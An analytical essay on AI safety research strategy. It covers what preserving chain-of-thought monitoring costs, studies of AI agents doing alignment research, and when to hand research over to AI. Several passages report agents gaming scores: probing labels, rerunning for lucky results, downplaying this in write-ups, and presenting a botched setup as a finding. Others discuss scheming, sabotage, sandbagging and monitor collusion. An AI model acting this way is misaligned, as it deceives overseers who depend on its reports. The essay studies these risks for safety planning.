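### When preservation costs too much

Korbak and colleagues warn against unconditional commitments not to train on the chain of thought. They would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and they find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of this training could make models much better aligned. A developer that had made such a commitment couldn't use them.

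A better commitment would specify how much oversight a developer must maintain and let the developer choose the method. OpenAI's wording allows this, since it says monitoring could rely on activations or other methods instead of the chain of thought. But a developer might accept a replacement before anyone has shown that it works, so the commitment should require the new method to do at least as well as the old one on the same tests before the developer stops using the old one.

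The cost of preserving a technique depends on what the developer has to give up. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Raschka describes a more careful comparison, between models with the same size, memory use and computation per token, in which the estimated saving in training was 6.8% to 18%. If a looped model cost $100 million to train (an illustrative figure), an equally good model without looping would cost $107 million to $122 million by the more careful estimate, and $200 million to $1 billion by the studies Kahn cites.

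If the careful estimate is right, a rich company could afford to avoid looping. But this may not preserve much monitorability, because OpenAI attributes most of the loss so far to other causes. Forgoing better pre-training would probably preserve more, but the developer would fall behind its competitors. A developer could also pay for longer reasoning, since monitors generally do better with longer chains of thought, though making a model write more may not make its reasoning more revealing.

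How much work a replacement would take is even less certain. Probes take little compute to run, but developers have to retrain them for each new model, and probes can't replace a person who reads a chain of thought and notices a problem nobody expected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal, but also says that Astra's results show the need for other ways to check a model's alignment.

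A developer can preserve the old technique while it builds a new one. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping reasoning readable costs $10 million a month, and that a replacement costs $60 million, takes 12 months to build and costs nothing to run. Building the replacement while preserving the old technique costs $180 million in total, the same as 18 months of preservation alone. The replacement is therefore cheaper only if the developer needs protection for more than 18 months. If the replacement has a 50% chance of working, the break-even point rises to 24 months.

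The developer could save $120 million by abandoning readable reasoning at once, but it would then go a year without this monitoring. That makes sense only if the monitoring would prevent less than $10 million of expected harm a month. Abandoning readable reasoning would also be harder to reverse than waiting, because by the time the developer wanted to switch back, it might have built its models and products around the new architecture.

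## How much cheaper will the same research be later?

In the chain-of-thought monitoring example, the replacement cost the same whenever the developer built it. In practice, the price may fall as AI agents take over more of the research. During 2026, several groups compared agents and people on the same research problems. Their results allow a first estimate of how much the price has fallen, and for which kinds of work.

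### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for a harder problem, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a teacher with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion, which had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better.

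The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the student's best possible score is 80%. If the student reaches 75% by learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.75.

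Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. Each was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace and a vague hint about where to start, and the agents shared their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Computing and use of the model cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

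The agents' result is much better, but not clearly cheaper. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. The agents cost about as much, $18,000, to reach 0.97, though they may have passed 0.23 early and cheaply.

The $18,000 also excludes the staff time that went into the datasets, including substantial effort by Wen and colleagues to remove patterns that agents could exploit. The agents started with the team's code for the earlier methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of their progress may have come from fitting the test.

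Some of it was plainly cheating. An agent could work out the correct label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and found that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very tight, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

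Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also tested the agents' two best methods on other kinds of data. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, because it relied on the student model's predictions before training, which were poor on code.

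Finally, Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 in the experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect that they read the model's preferences too crudely. But they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they came from. A safety team that needed a method for a frontier model would have had to spend more than the initial $18,000.

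### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested agents on a broader set of problems, covering ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train a small open model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

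Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. If it left either benchmark unimproved, it would score zero.

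The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the measure of success. None of them significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also transferred much better than the methods from April. All ten worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the success depended on people picking several good benchmarks.

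For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

However, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' winning methods closed 85%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and the researchers might have made up much of that difference with a few rounds of revision.

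An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. The ratio of nearly 40 overstates the saving, because five agents worked at once and each also needed a chip. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128 in fees. Renting their chips would add about $80 at $2.50 an hour each, a typical price for the slightly older H100. So it cost roughly $200 for the agents to overtake ideas that cost up to $1,200 each, not counting the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks. The April figure of $22 includes computing and the August figure of $4 doesn't, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the price fell.

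Chen and colleagues used another model to look for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which they excluded. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. No winning method involved cheating. But the model checking for cheating read the agents' chains of thought, so this check will weaken if models' written reasoning becomes less revealing.

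The study also tested whether human guidance helped. In 30 runs the agents started from one of the researchers' ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Both still relied on human expertise, because people had chosen the problems and benchmarks and all the agents began by reading the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed followed a single published technique.

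The last experiment was closer to real use. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. They tested more than 50 solutions within 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This result is more encouraging than April's attempt on Sonnet 4, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the tests covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a frontier model normally goes through.

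### What has doubled every three months

The example of a team waiting for better tools assumed that the team's speed would double every three months. Only TasteVal measured a rate close to that, and Jaffe and Sherburn were measuring something narrower than a team's speed.

They set eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model they were testing decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every case, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt became the baseline. The main measure is:

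compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the best models of their time, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

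The three-month doubling is in how efficiently models use computing time for experiments. The quality of their final results has risen much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that final scores, regardless of the computing time used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Neither figure is a price, but the study includes one price comparison. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including pay and computing. The agent was about 32 times cheaper, and its work was at least as good.

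A team deciding whether to wait should apply the three-month figure only to the time its experiments spend running. Suppose a 12-week project includes four weeks of running experiments. If everything else stays the same, the project would take ten weeks if the team started in three months, nine if it started in six, and never less than eight. Using the waiting formula as if the whole project became twice as fast every three months would greatly exaggerate the benefit of delay.

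The tasks were also unusually easy to score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn created a version that hid how the scoring worked, which is closer to ordinary research. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

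The agents themselves will probably keep getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch AI report that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Agents can get cheaper even while chips become more expensive to rent, as they did in spring 2026, because newer models need less computing for the same work.

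### Which research gets cheap first

The Anthropic experiments and TasteVal gave the agents a numerical score to improve. Much safety research has no such score, so agents will take longer to make that research cheap.

Agents help most when someone can easily tell a good result from one that only looks good, which Bowkis and colleagues think is hard on fuzzy tasks. For example, an agent could improve a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score a hundred times without making the autoencoder any better at catching a dangerous model, because the score is an imperfect measure of what researchers care about.

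The savings also depend on whether many agents can work at once. A team that wants to try 50 training methods can give each one to a different agent. Serial work, in which each step depends on the last, gains much less from extra agents. A theory project, for example, may be stuck on one central question that nobody knows how to divide. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that even experiments are partly serial, because more chips allow more experiments in each round, but more rounds of learning from results take more time.

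The August agents each completed about 30 rounds in two days, because training took half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model has been working on its own for days. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take three months, no matter how many agents took part. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

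A project becomes cheap sooner if a team can break it into short tasks, because agents can manage work that takes a person a few hours before they can manage work that takes a month. Building 50 new datasets might be easy to split among 50 agents, but if each dataset needs a month of sustained work, the agents will be of limited use until they can handle month-long tasks.

In March 2026, the alignment researcher David Africa used a similar set of properties to make forecasts in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He asked how easily someone can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task draws on. These properties tend to go together, so he sorted alignment research into four categories.

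| Category | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents can do week-long empirical projects by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no big change within 18 months |
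| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | The last to be automated, and not substantially within 18 months |

Africa concluded that funders should stop paying mainly for execution and instead look for people who can choose directions and turn vague worries into precise questions. He thought most research programmes he knew were short of precise questions rather than people to run experiments.

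### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast window for specified execution runs from September 2026 to March 2027, and the forecast looks roughly right so far. In TasteVal, a coding agent turned brief descriptions of experiments into working code for both experts and models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs. They dropped a simple chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

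But agents still have trouble implementing methods from papers, which was one of Africa's examples of this category. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to improve on a strong training method, then compared their results with those of a recent paper that had done so. The paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and Astra based its method on a partial version of the paper's technique. Neither model fully matched the paper's results.

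The same test shows that agents are still far from doing open-ended work reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which hadn't seen the paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find an equally good method. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned it only briefly in its write-up.

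Owen and Bye's result is hard to reconcile with the August study unless the two required different things. Agents in the August study could succeed by adapting published methods, but Owen and Bye wanted something new, which seems to be what agents are worst at. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal, and it found no components that were new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so new components may be rare in projects this short. Owen and Bye's test also rests on a single paper, and stronger models have come out since.

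Africa expected automation of well-specified mathematics and theory to lag behind experimental work by 6 to 12 months, which now looks too cautious. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that by November AI was solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". This is perhaps unsurprising, because mathematicians can check a proof. It is weaker evidence that AI can automate the theory that alignment needs, where the difficult step is often deciding what to prove.

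Nobody has tested formalisation directly, and Africa himself called the evidence thin. The most relevant results come from Epoch AI. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October round of these tests, models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Africa counts designing an informative experiment as part of formalisation.

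In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that makes this mistake in a safety test could report a nonexistent danger or miss a real one.

The best models in October met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Hong and colleagues stress that this still counts as failing the task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes, and that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. The saving may therefore stay small until the output is good enough to use without repairs, and then grow suddenly.

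*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), not to be confused with TasteVal, tests strategic judgement directly. Experienced researchers rated proposals for AI safety research, and the test uses 92 pairs in which they clearly preferred one proposal. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so most models were hard to distinguish from chance.

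The researchers often disagreed with one another too. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals and 68% afterwards, counting only the judgements they felt strongly about. This makes it hard to tell when an agent's judgement is good enough, let alone what it is worth. Hall and Myers found a similar gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

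Africa expects people with good judgement about which problems to define to become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. In August, starting from an experienced researcher's idea didn't help the agents at all. That doesn't contradict Africa's claim, because those ideas were about how to solve a problem that someone had already defined and could already measure.

### What a lower price does to a whole project

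Research has become much cheaper on tasks with a clear score, where agents now match or beat experts for between a sixth and a thirtieth of the cost. The cost of deciding what to measure is poorly known, because the studies mostly leave it out.

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took an average of 30 hours to design and build. At their rate of $119 an hour for experts, that is about $3,600, or nearly 13 times the cost of an agent's attempt. They could spread this cost over many attempts, but a safety team with a new problem may need the answer only once. They also chose tasks that were easy to score, and a good measure of deception in a frontier model would surely take far longer to build.

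This limits how much a whole project can save. If a is the share of today's cost that agents can take over, and they do that part k times more cheaply, then:

later cost as a share of today's = 1 − a + a/k

The table uses TasteVal's ratio of 32 for k, and then a ratio ten times as high. The shares in the first column are illustrative.

| Share of the cost that agents can take over | Later cost if agents are 32 times cheaper | Later cost if agents are 320 times cheaper |
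|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 10% |
| 50% | 52% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |

A further tenfold fall in the price of agents would save little, because most of the remaining cost is people's work. A team that can hand over half of its project to agents today would save 48% of its original budget by doing so now, and only another 2% by waiting for that price drop. If checking the agents' work adds 15% of the original budget, the project would cost 67% of that budget instead of 52%.

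Waiting saves a lot more only if agents can take over a larger share of the work. If that share rises from 50% to 90%, the cost falls from 52% of today's to 13%. Africa's forecast implies that this won't happen before September 2027 for projects that are mainly formalisation and judgement, but he also thought that a breakthrough in checking alignment claims could bring it forward with little warning. Signs of the change may be hard to detect, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

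A trial is cheap enough that a team doesn't have to rely on published averages. At the August prices, with each chip at $2.50 an hour, running five agents around the clock for a day costs about $780. The team should record the hours its own staff spend setting up the problem and checking the results, because those hours will largely determine the cost of the full project.

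## Does work done now still matter once AI does most of the research?

If AI agents come to do most safety research, today's work may be a small share of the total. It could still matter a great deal, because some of it affects how good later research is, and some has to be finished before people can safely hand the research over to AI.

### Early work and late work

In a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considers when to work on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He describes one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

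Later work has an advantage because people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that a different danger mattered more, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made the work much easier.

Work that changes a field's direction, which Ord calls course setting, is more valuable early because people waste more effort the longer they follow a wrong course. Self-improvement, such as training or better management, and growth, such as recruiting people or investing money, are also more valuable the earlier they happen. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage has to wait for the one before, so adding people later can't make up for a late start.

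Based on a survey of experts, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. With the risk that far off, he thought it plausible that specific research done immediately would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended focusing on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade before turning to specific risks.

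That decade is over, and a team whose technique may be obsolete in a year has a much shorter horizon, which reduces the value of self-improvement and growth the most. Suppose a month of training makes a researcher 10% more productive. (The numbers in this paragraph and the next are illustrative.) The training adds about three years' worth of work over 30 years, but only 1.1 months' worth over one year, barely more than the month it took. A research community that grows by 20% a year would be more than 200 times as large after 30 years if nothing slowed it down, but only 44% larger after two.

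Course setting is still valuable if it is quick. A team with a year left that spends one month finding an approach twice as productive can do 22 months' worth of work instead of 12. If the search takes six months, the team gains nothing.

Nearsightedness is in one respect less of a problem than it was in 2014, because researchers can already study models similar to the ones that will be dangerous next year. But the prospect of better tools is now a stronger reason to wait, at least for the kinds of research that agents are making easier.

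Serial depth matters more on a short horizon. Ord was least certain about this effect because the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most. In 2014, a two-year chain of research could have waited until the 2030s, but it has to start now if the results are needed in two years. AI may shorten many of the stages, but not all. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists some that AI may hardly speed up, such as improving physical security and changing an organisation's culture.

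### The argument for leaving it to AI

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines a model's internals for signs that it has reached an answer in an unusual way. A researcher working on this technique might stop for now if she believes that AI will later be able to do much of the work, and that people won't need the technique to use that AI safely. If both are true, it seems better to wait until AI can speed up the work.

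The argument for waiting until AI can develop a safety technique depends on two premises: AI can speed up the work, and people don't need the technique to use that AI safely. If the first is false, waiting saves no effort. If the second is false, people would have to trust the AI to develop the technique before they had the means to check the AI.

The argument also depends on nobody needing the technique for anything else in the meantime. If anomaly detection could stop one of today's models from helping with a cyberattack, delaying the research for two years because it will be easier then would not protect people who are attacked next year.

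Even if the argument is right, there is plenty to do now, because someone has to develop the less speculative techniques that will make the first automated researchers safe to use. One example is control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm even if a model tried to get around them.

People can also work on problems that matter for later systems but that early AI will do little to speed up. Ideally, solving such a problem would let AI do the work that follows. In interpretability, for instance, AI might struggle to decide what counts as a good explanation of a network's behaviour. Once people have a precise test, AI can search for explanations that pass it. One such test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network behaves the same way.

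The argument has two limits. Good concepts are hard to develop without trying them out on real models, so a team that works on definitions may have to run some experiments that AI could later run with less effort. Running them by hand may also teach the team how to automate them. But the team would probably need fewer experiments, and different ones, than if the results were its main product.

The other reason is that forecasts of what AI will automate first are unreliable. Africa's forecast for mathematics, for example, proved too cautious within months. A funder should therefore shift some, but not all, of its spending towards work that seems hard to automate.

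The same reasoning can help a team decide the order of its projects. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that a team planning a large engineering project write a detailed proposal now, work on other things, and hand the proposal to agents once they can carry it out. In the post's example, the team completes ten small projects in six months and the large one in another two, instead of working only on the large one for seven months. The large project therefore finishes a month later.

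### Adding and multiplying

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) describes two ways human and AI research might combine. In the additive model, a problem is solved once the research done by people and AI adds up to a certain amount. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI carries out, so the better they understand the problem, the more useful all of that research becomes.

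Suppose, for illustration, that a safety problem needs 100 units of research and AI will do 10 units a month. In the additive model, a team that does five units now shortens the later work from 10 months to 9.5. In the multiplicative model, a team that makes the human supervisors 10% more effective raises the pace to 11 units a month, which shortens the work to 9.1 months.

Which team helps more depends on how much research the problem needs. The table gives the time the later work takes, in months.

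| Research needed | No early work | Five units done now | Supervisors 10% more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 55 units | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 units | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 units | 100.0 | 99.5 | 90.9 |

Five units of research save half a month regardless of the problem's size, while better supervision speeds up all the research that remains. So a team that thinks its problem is nearly solved should probably just work on it. If the problem is likely to need far more research than people could do themselves, learning to supervise that research well is a better use of time.

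One commenter on the post doubted that supervision skill would limit research for long. If it matters for only the first three months, after which agents do equally well without expert supervisors, the 10% improvement saves nine days on the 100-unit problem. Supervision skill has to matter for at least five months for the improvement to save as much time as doing five units now.

This commenter would rather work on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI whose work they can't fully check. Methods include monitoring a model's reasoning and having AI systems debate each other. Better oversight might let a developer use a more powerful model without taking more risk. If that let the developer switch after four months to a model that does 20 units a month, the work would take seven months instead of ten. Progress on oversight would also help with everyone's problems, whereas expertise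 in one problem mostly helps with that one.

Another participant objected that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to say that two deployments are equally risky, and that learning to do so would take fundamental research. The commenter replied that it is enough for a safety team to be equally worried about both. That standard is workable but depends on the team's judgement, so it again requires people who understand the problem well.

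Both models also assume that AI can do any part of the research at a steady pace. *Does AI speed up research?* (2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks every apple below a certain height and leaves the rest. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms that would take a person about a week, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models this limit more generally, with AI's effect on a field's speed depending on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

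Suppose agents can do only 95 of the 100 units. While they work, people do the other five one after another, and each takes three months. The problem then takes 15 months, even if the agents finish sooner. Doing five of the agents' units in advance saves no time, but doing one of the human units in advance saves three months.

It may be even better to turn work that needs humans into work that AI agents can do. The commenter who favoured oversight also recommended problems that a few years of hard work might make easy for AI to accelerate, such as the theoretical research of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A precise test of whether an explanation is good would likewise make interpretability research easy for AI to accelerate.

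### What has to be ready before the handover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people should aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could then use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

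His argument for this order is that an aligned superintelligence could also do alignment research, so it would itself count as an alignment MVP. Building an MVP therefore can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. If he is right, work done now only has to be good enough to make the first automated researchers trustworthy, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem or last until superintelligence arrives.

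Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, but that it could easily fail because people can't evaluate the research, don't prevent AI from undermining it, or don't give it enough resources.

Some kinds of research are easier to evaluate than others. Sometimes people only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might deceive its developers, they can often do little more than think and argue, which has a poor record of settling disagreements. He would automate experimental work first, then use it to test methods for judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

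Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that experimental work can be relied on this much, because someone still has to decide what many experiments imply together. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false in a way that hides the danger from every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Having agents produce another hundred studies based on the same assumption wouldn't bring this below 10%. Finding the shared assumption would help, but agents trained on the same data may all overlook it.

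Carlsmith's next worry is scheming, in which AI secretly works against its developers to gain power. A scheming AI might sabotage its research, or deliberately do worse than it could. The first AI systems capable of this research may not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models, which he thinks are very unlikely to be scheming. If they do scheme, developers might be able to detect and prevent it. As a last and frightening resort, developers could restrict a scheming AI to research that people can check very thoroughly. All of this depends on having tests and safeguards in place before the AI starts work.

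The remaining failures are more mundane. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research to train AI on and few experts to rate new work. Automating any task also takes what Carlsmith calls "schlep", tedious work such as building the right software and interfaces. Above all, developers may not leave enough time. An automated researcher that arrives during very rapid progress may have only months to do work that should have taken years.

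*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. It describes this forecast as highly uncertain and based on only about a week of work. Shah and colleagues expected little or no gap between capabilities and safety research for the foreseeable future, so the size of the gap is an open question. Preparation is useful in either case, but more urgent if safety research will fall behind.

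A rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, suggests how much preparation could help. In his quite optimistic scenario, AI makes research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. Those two years would produce 13 years' worth of research, 11 more than usual. He thinks developers might lose half the benefit to delays in adopting the new systems, the overhead of using them safely and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, which leaves about six extra years. If preparation cut the loss from a half to a third (an illustrative figure), it would add nearly two more years' worth of research.

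*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests that teams could prepare by building safety procedures that accept any new model on the day it becomes available, much as some coding tools improve as soon as their developers plug in a better model. For example, before using a new model as a monitor, they would already have tests for whether it deliberately does badly when tested and whether it would collude with the model it watches. They could also write up well-defined projects for agents and develop measures of success that are hard to game. Otherwise, people might have to choose among thousands of AI-generated proposals with little time to understand them.

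The post predicts that AI as good as the top human researchers will supersede almost all of this preparation, but still recommends doing it so that each generation of AI can immediately start improving the safety of the next.

### Do agents need expert guidance?

The multiplicative model implies that agents should do better research when people who understand the problem direct them. But in the August 2026 experiment, agents that started from experienced researchers' ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues also gave each of five agents a different human idea, and that didn't help either.

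This counts against a strong version of the model, in which any expert advice makes agents more productive. But the agents received only a starting idea, which they could abandon after giving it a fair try, and nobody supervised them after that. Many of the ideas were also weak. For three of the seven alignment failures, no human idea both reduced the failure and preserved the AI model's other abilities. How agents perform after starting from an idea that doesn't work is weak evidence about the value of a supervisor who can recognise a good idea.

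Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison "does not test whether human ideas help", because all the agents first read the same published research. When the team removed this reading stage in a separate test on sycophancy, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, research that people had already published helped the agents more than fresh advice did, which is a reason to do and publish research now, even for researchers who will never supervise an agent.

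The April experiment gave a different result. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents, each given a different vague direction, with nine given none. The agents with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without them soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Detailed ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse than vague directions, partly because many sounded sensible but failed in practice.

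So the directions may have helped mainly by getting the agents to try different approaches, and choosing a varied set takes much less expertise than knowing which approach will succeed. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need good research taste at all if they can try a wide range of ideas. The agents in the August experiment used a newer model and worked on other problems, so it is unclear why different directions helped in one experiment but not the other.

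In both experiments, the agents could use a score to see which ideas worked. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour doesn't need an expert to predict the result. When a problem has no clear score, someone has to judge each result, and a poor judge may send the agents further in the wrong direction. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as one of the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. That makes better judgement more valuable, but experience alone may not produce it.

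A later version of the August paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Agents have no score to improve on these failures until someone notices them and works out how to test for them. People's understanding may therefore increase what agents achieve mostly by improving the choice of what to measure. Neither experiment compared experts and novices on that choice.

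Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could come closer to settling the question. Teams of non-experts would use agents to work on research problems solved too recently for the solutions to be in the agents' training data. Researchers would vary how the teams are organised and how they review the agents' work, then compare the teams' answers with the known solutions. Adding teams led by experts would show how much a supervisor's understanding improves the results, and repeating the experiment with each new generation of agents would show how quickly that advantage shrinks.

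## Should safety work target today's architectures or be more general?

Safety work that relies on features of today's architectures may fail when those features change. More general work, such as theory or training researchers, should remain useful after such changes, but it usually takes longer and is harder to test. The choice depends partly on whether companies will still build AI the way they do now when it becomes dangerous.

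### The case for working on today's models

In Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues mostly chose methods that suit current models. They found it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they wanted protections that a developer could put in place quickly whenever needed (an "anytime" approach). Other approaches might give stronger and more general guarantees, but it was unclear whether they would be ready in time.

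The plan assumes that the current paradigm continues, and Shah and colleagues considered two ways this could be wrong. First, progress might stall before AI becomes dangerous. They thought this unlikely by 2030, because past gains came mainly from more computation, more data and better algorithms, and all three trends could plausibly continue at their recent pace. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and they cited a study that found it technically feasible for a run in 2030 to use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's.

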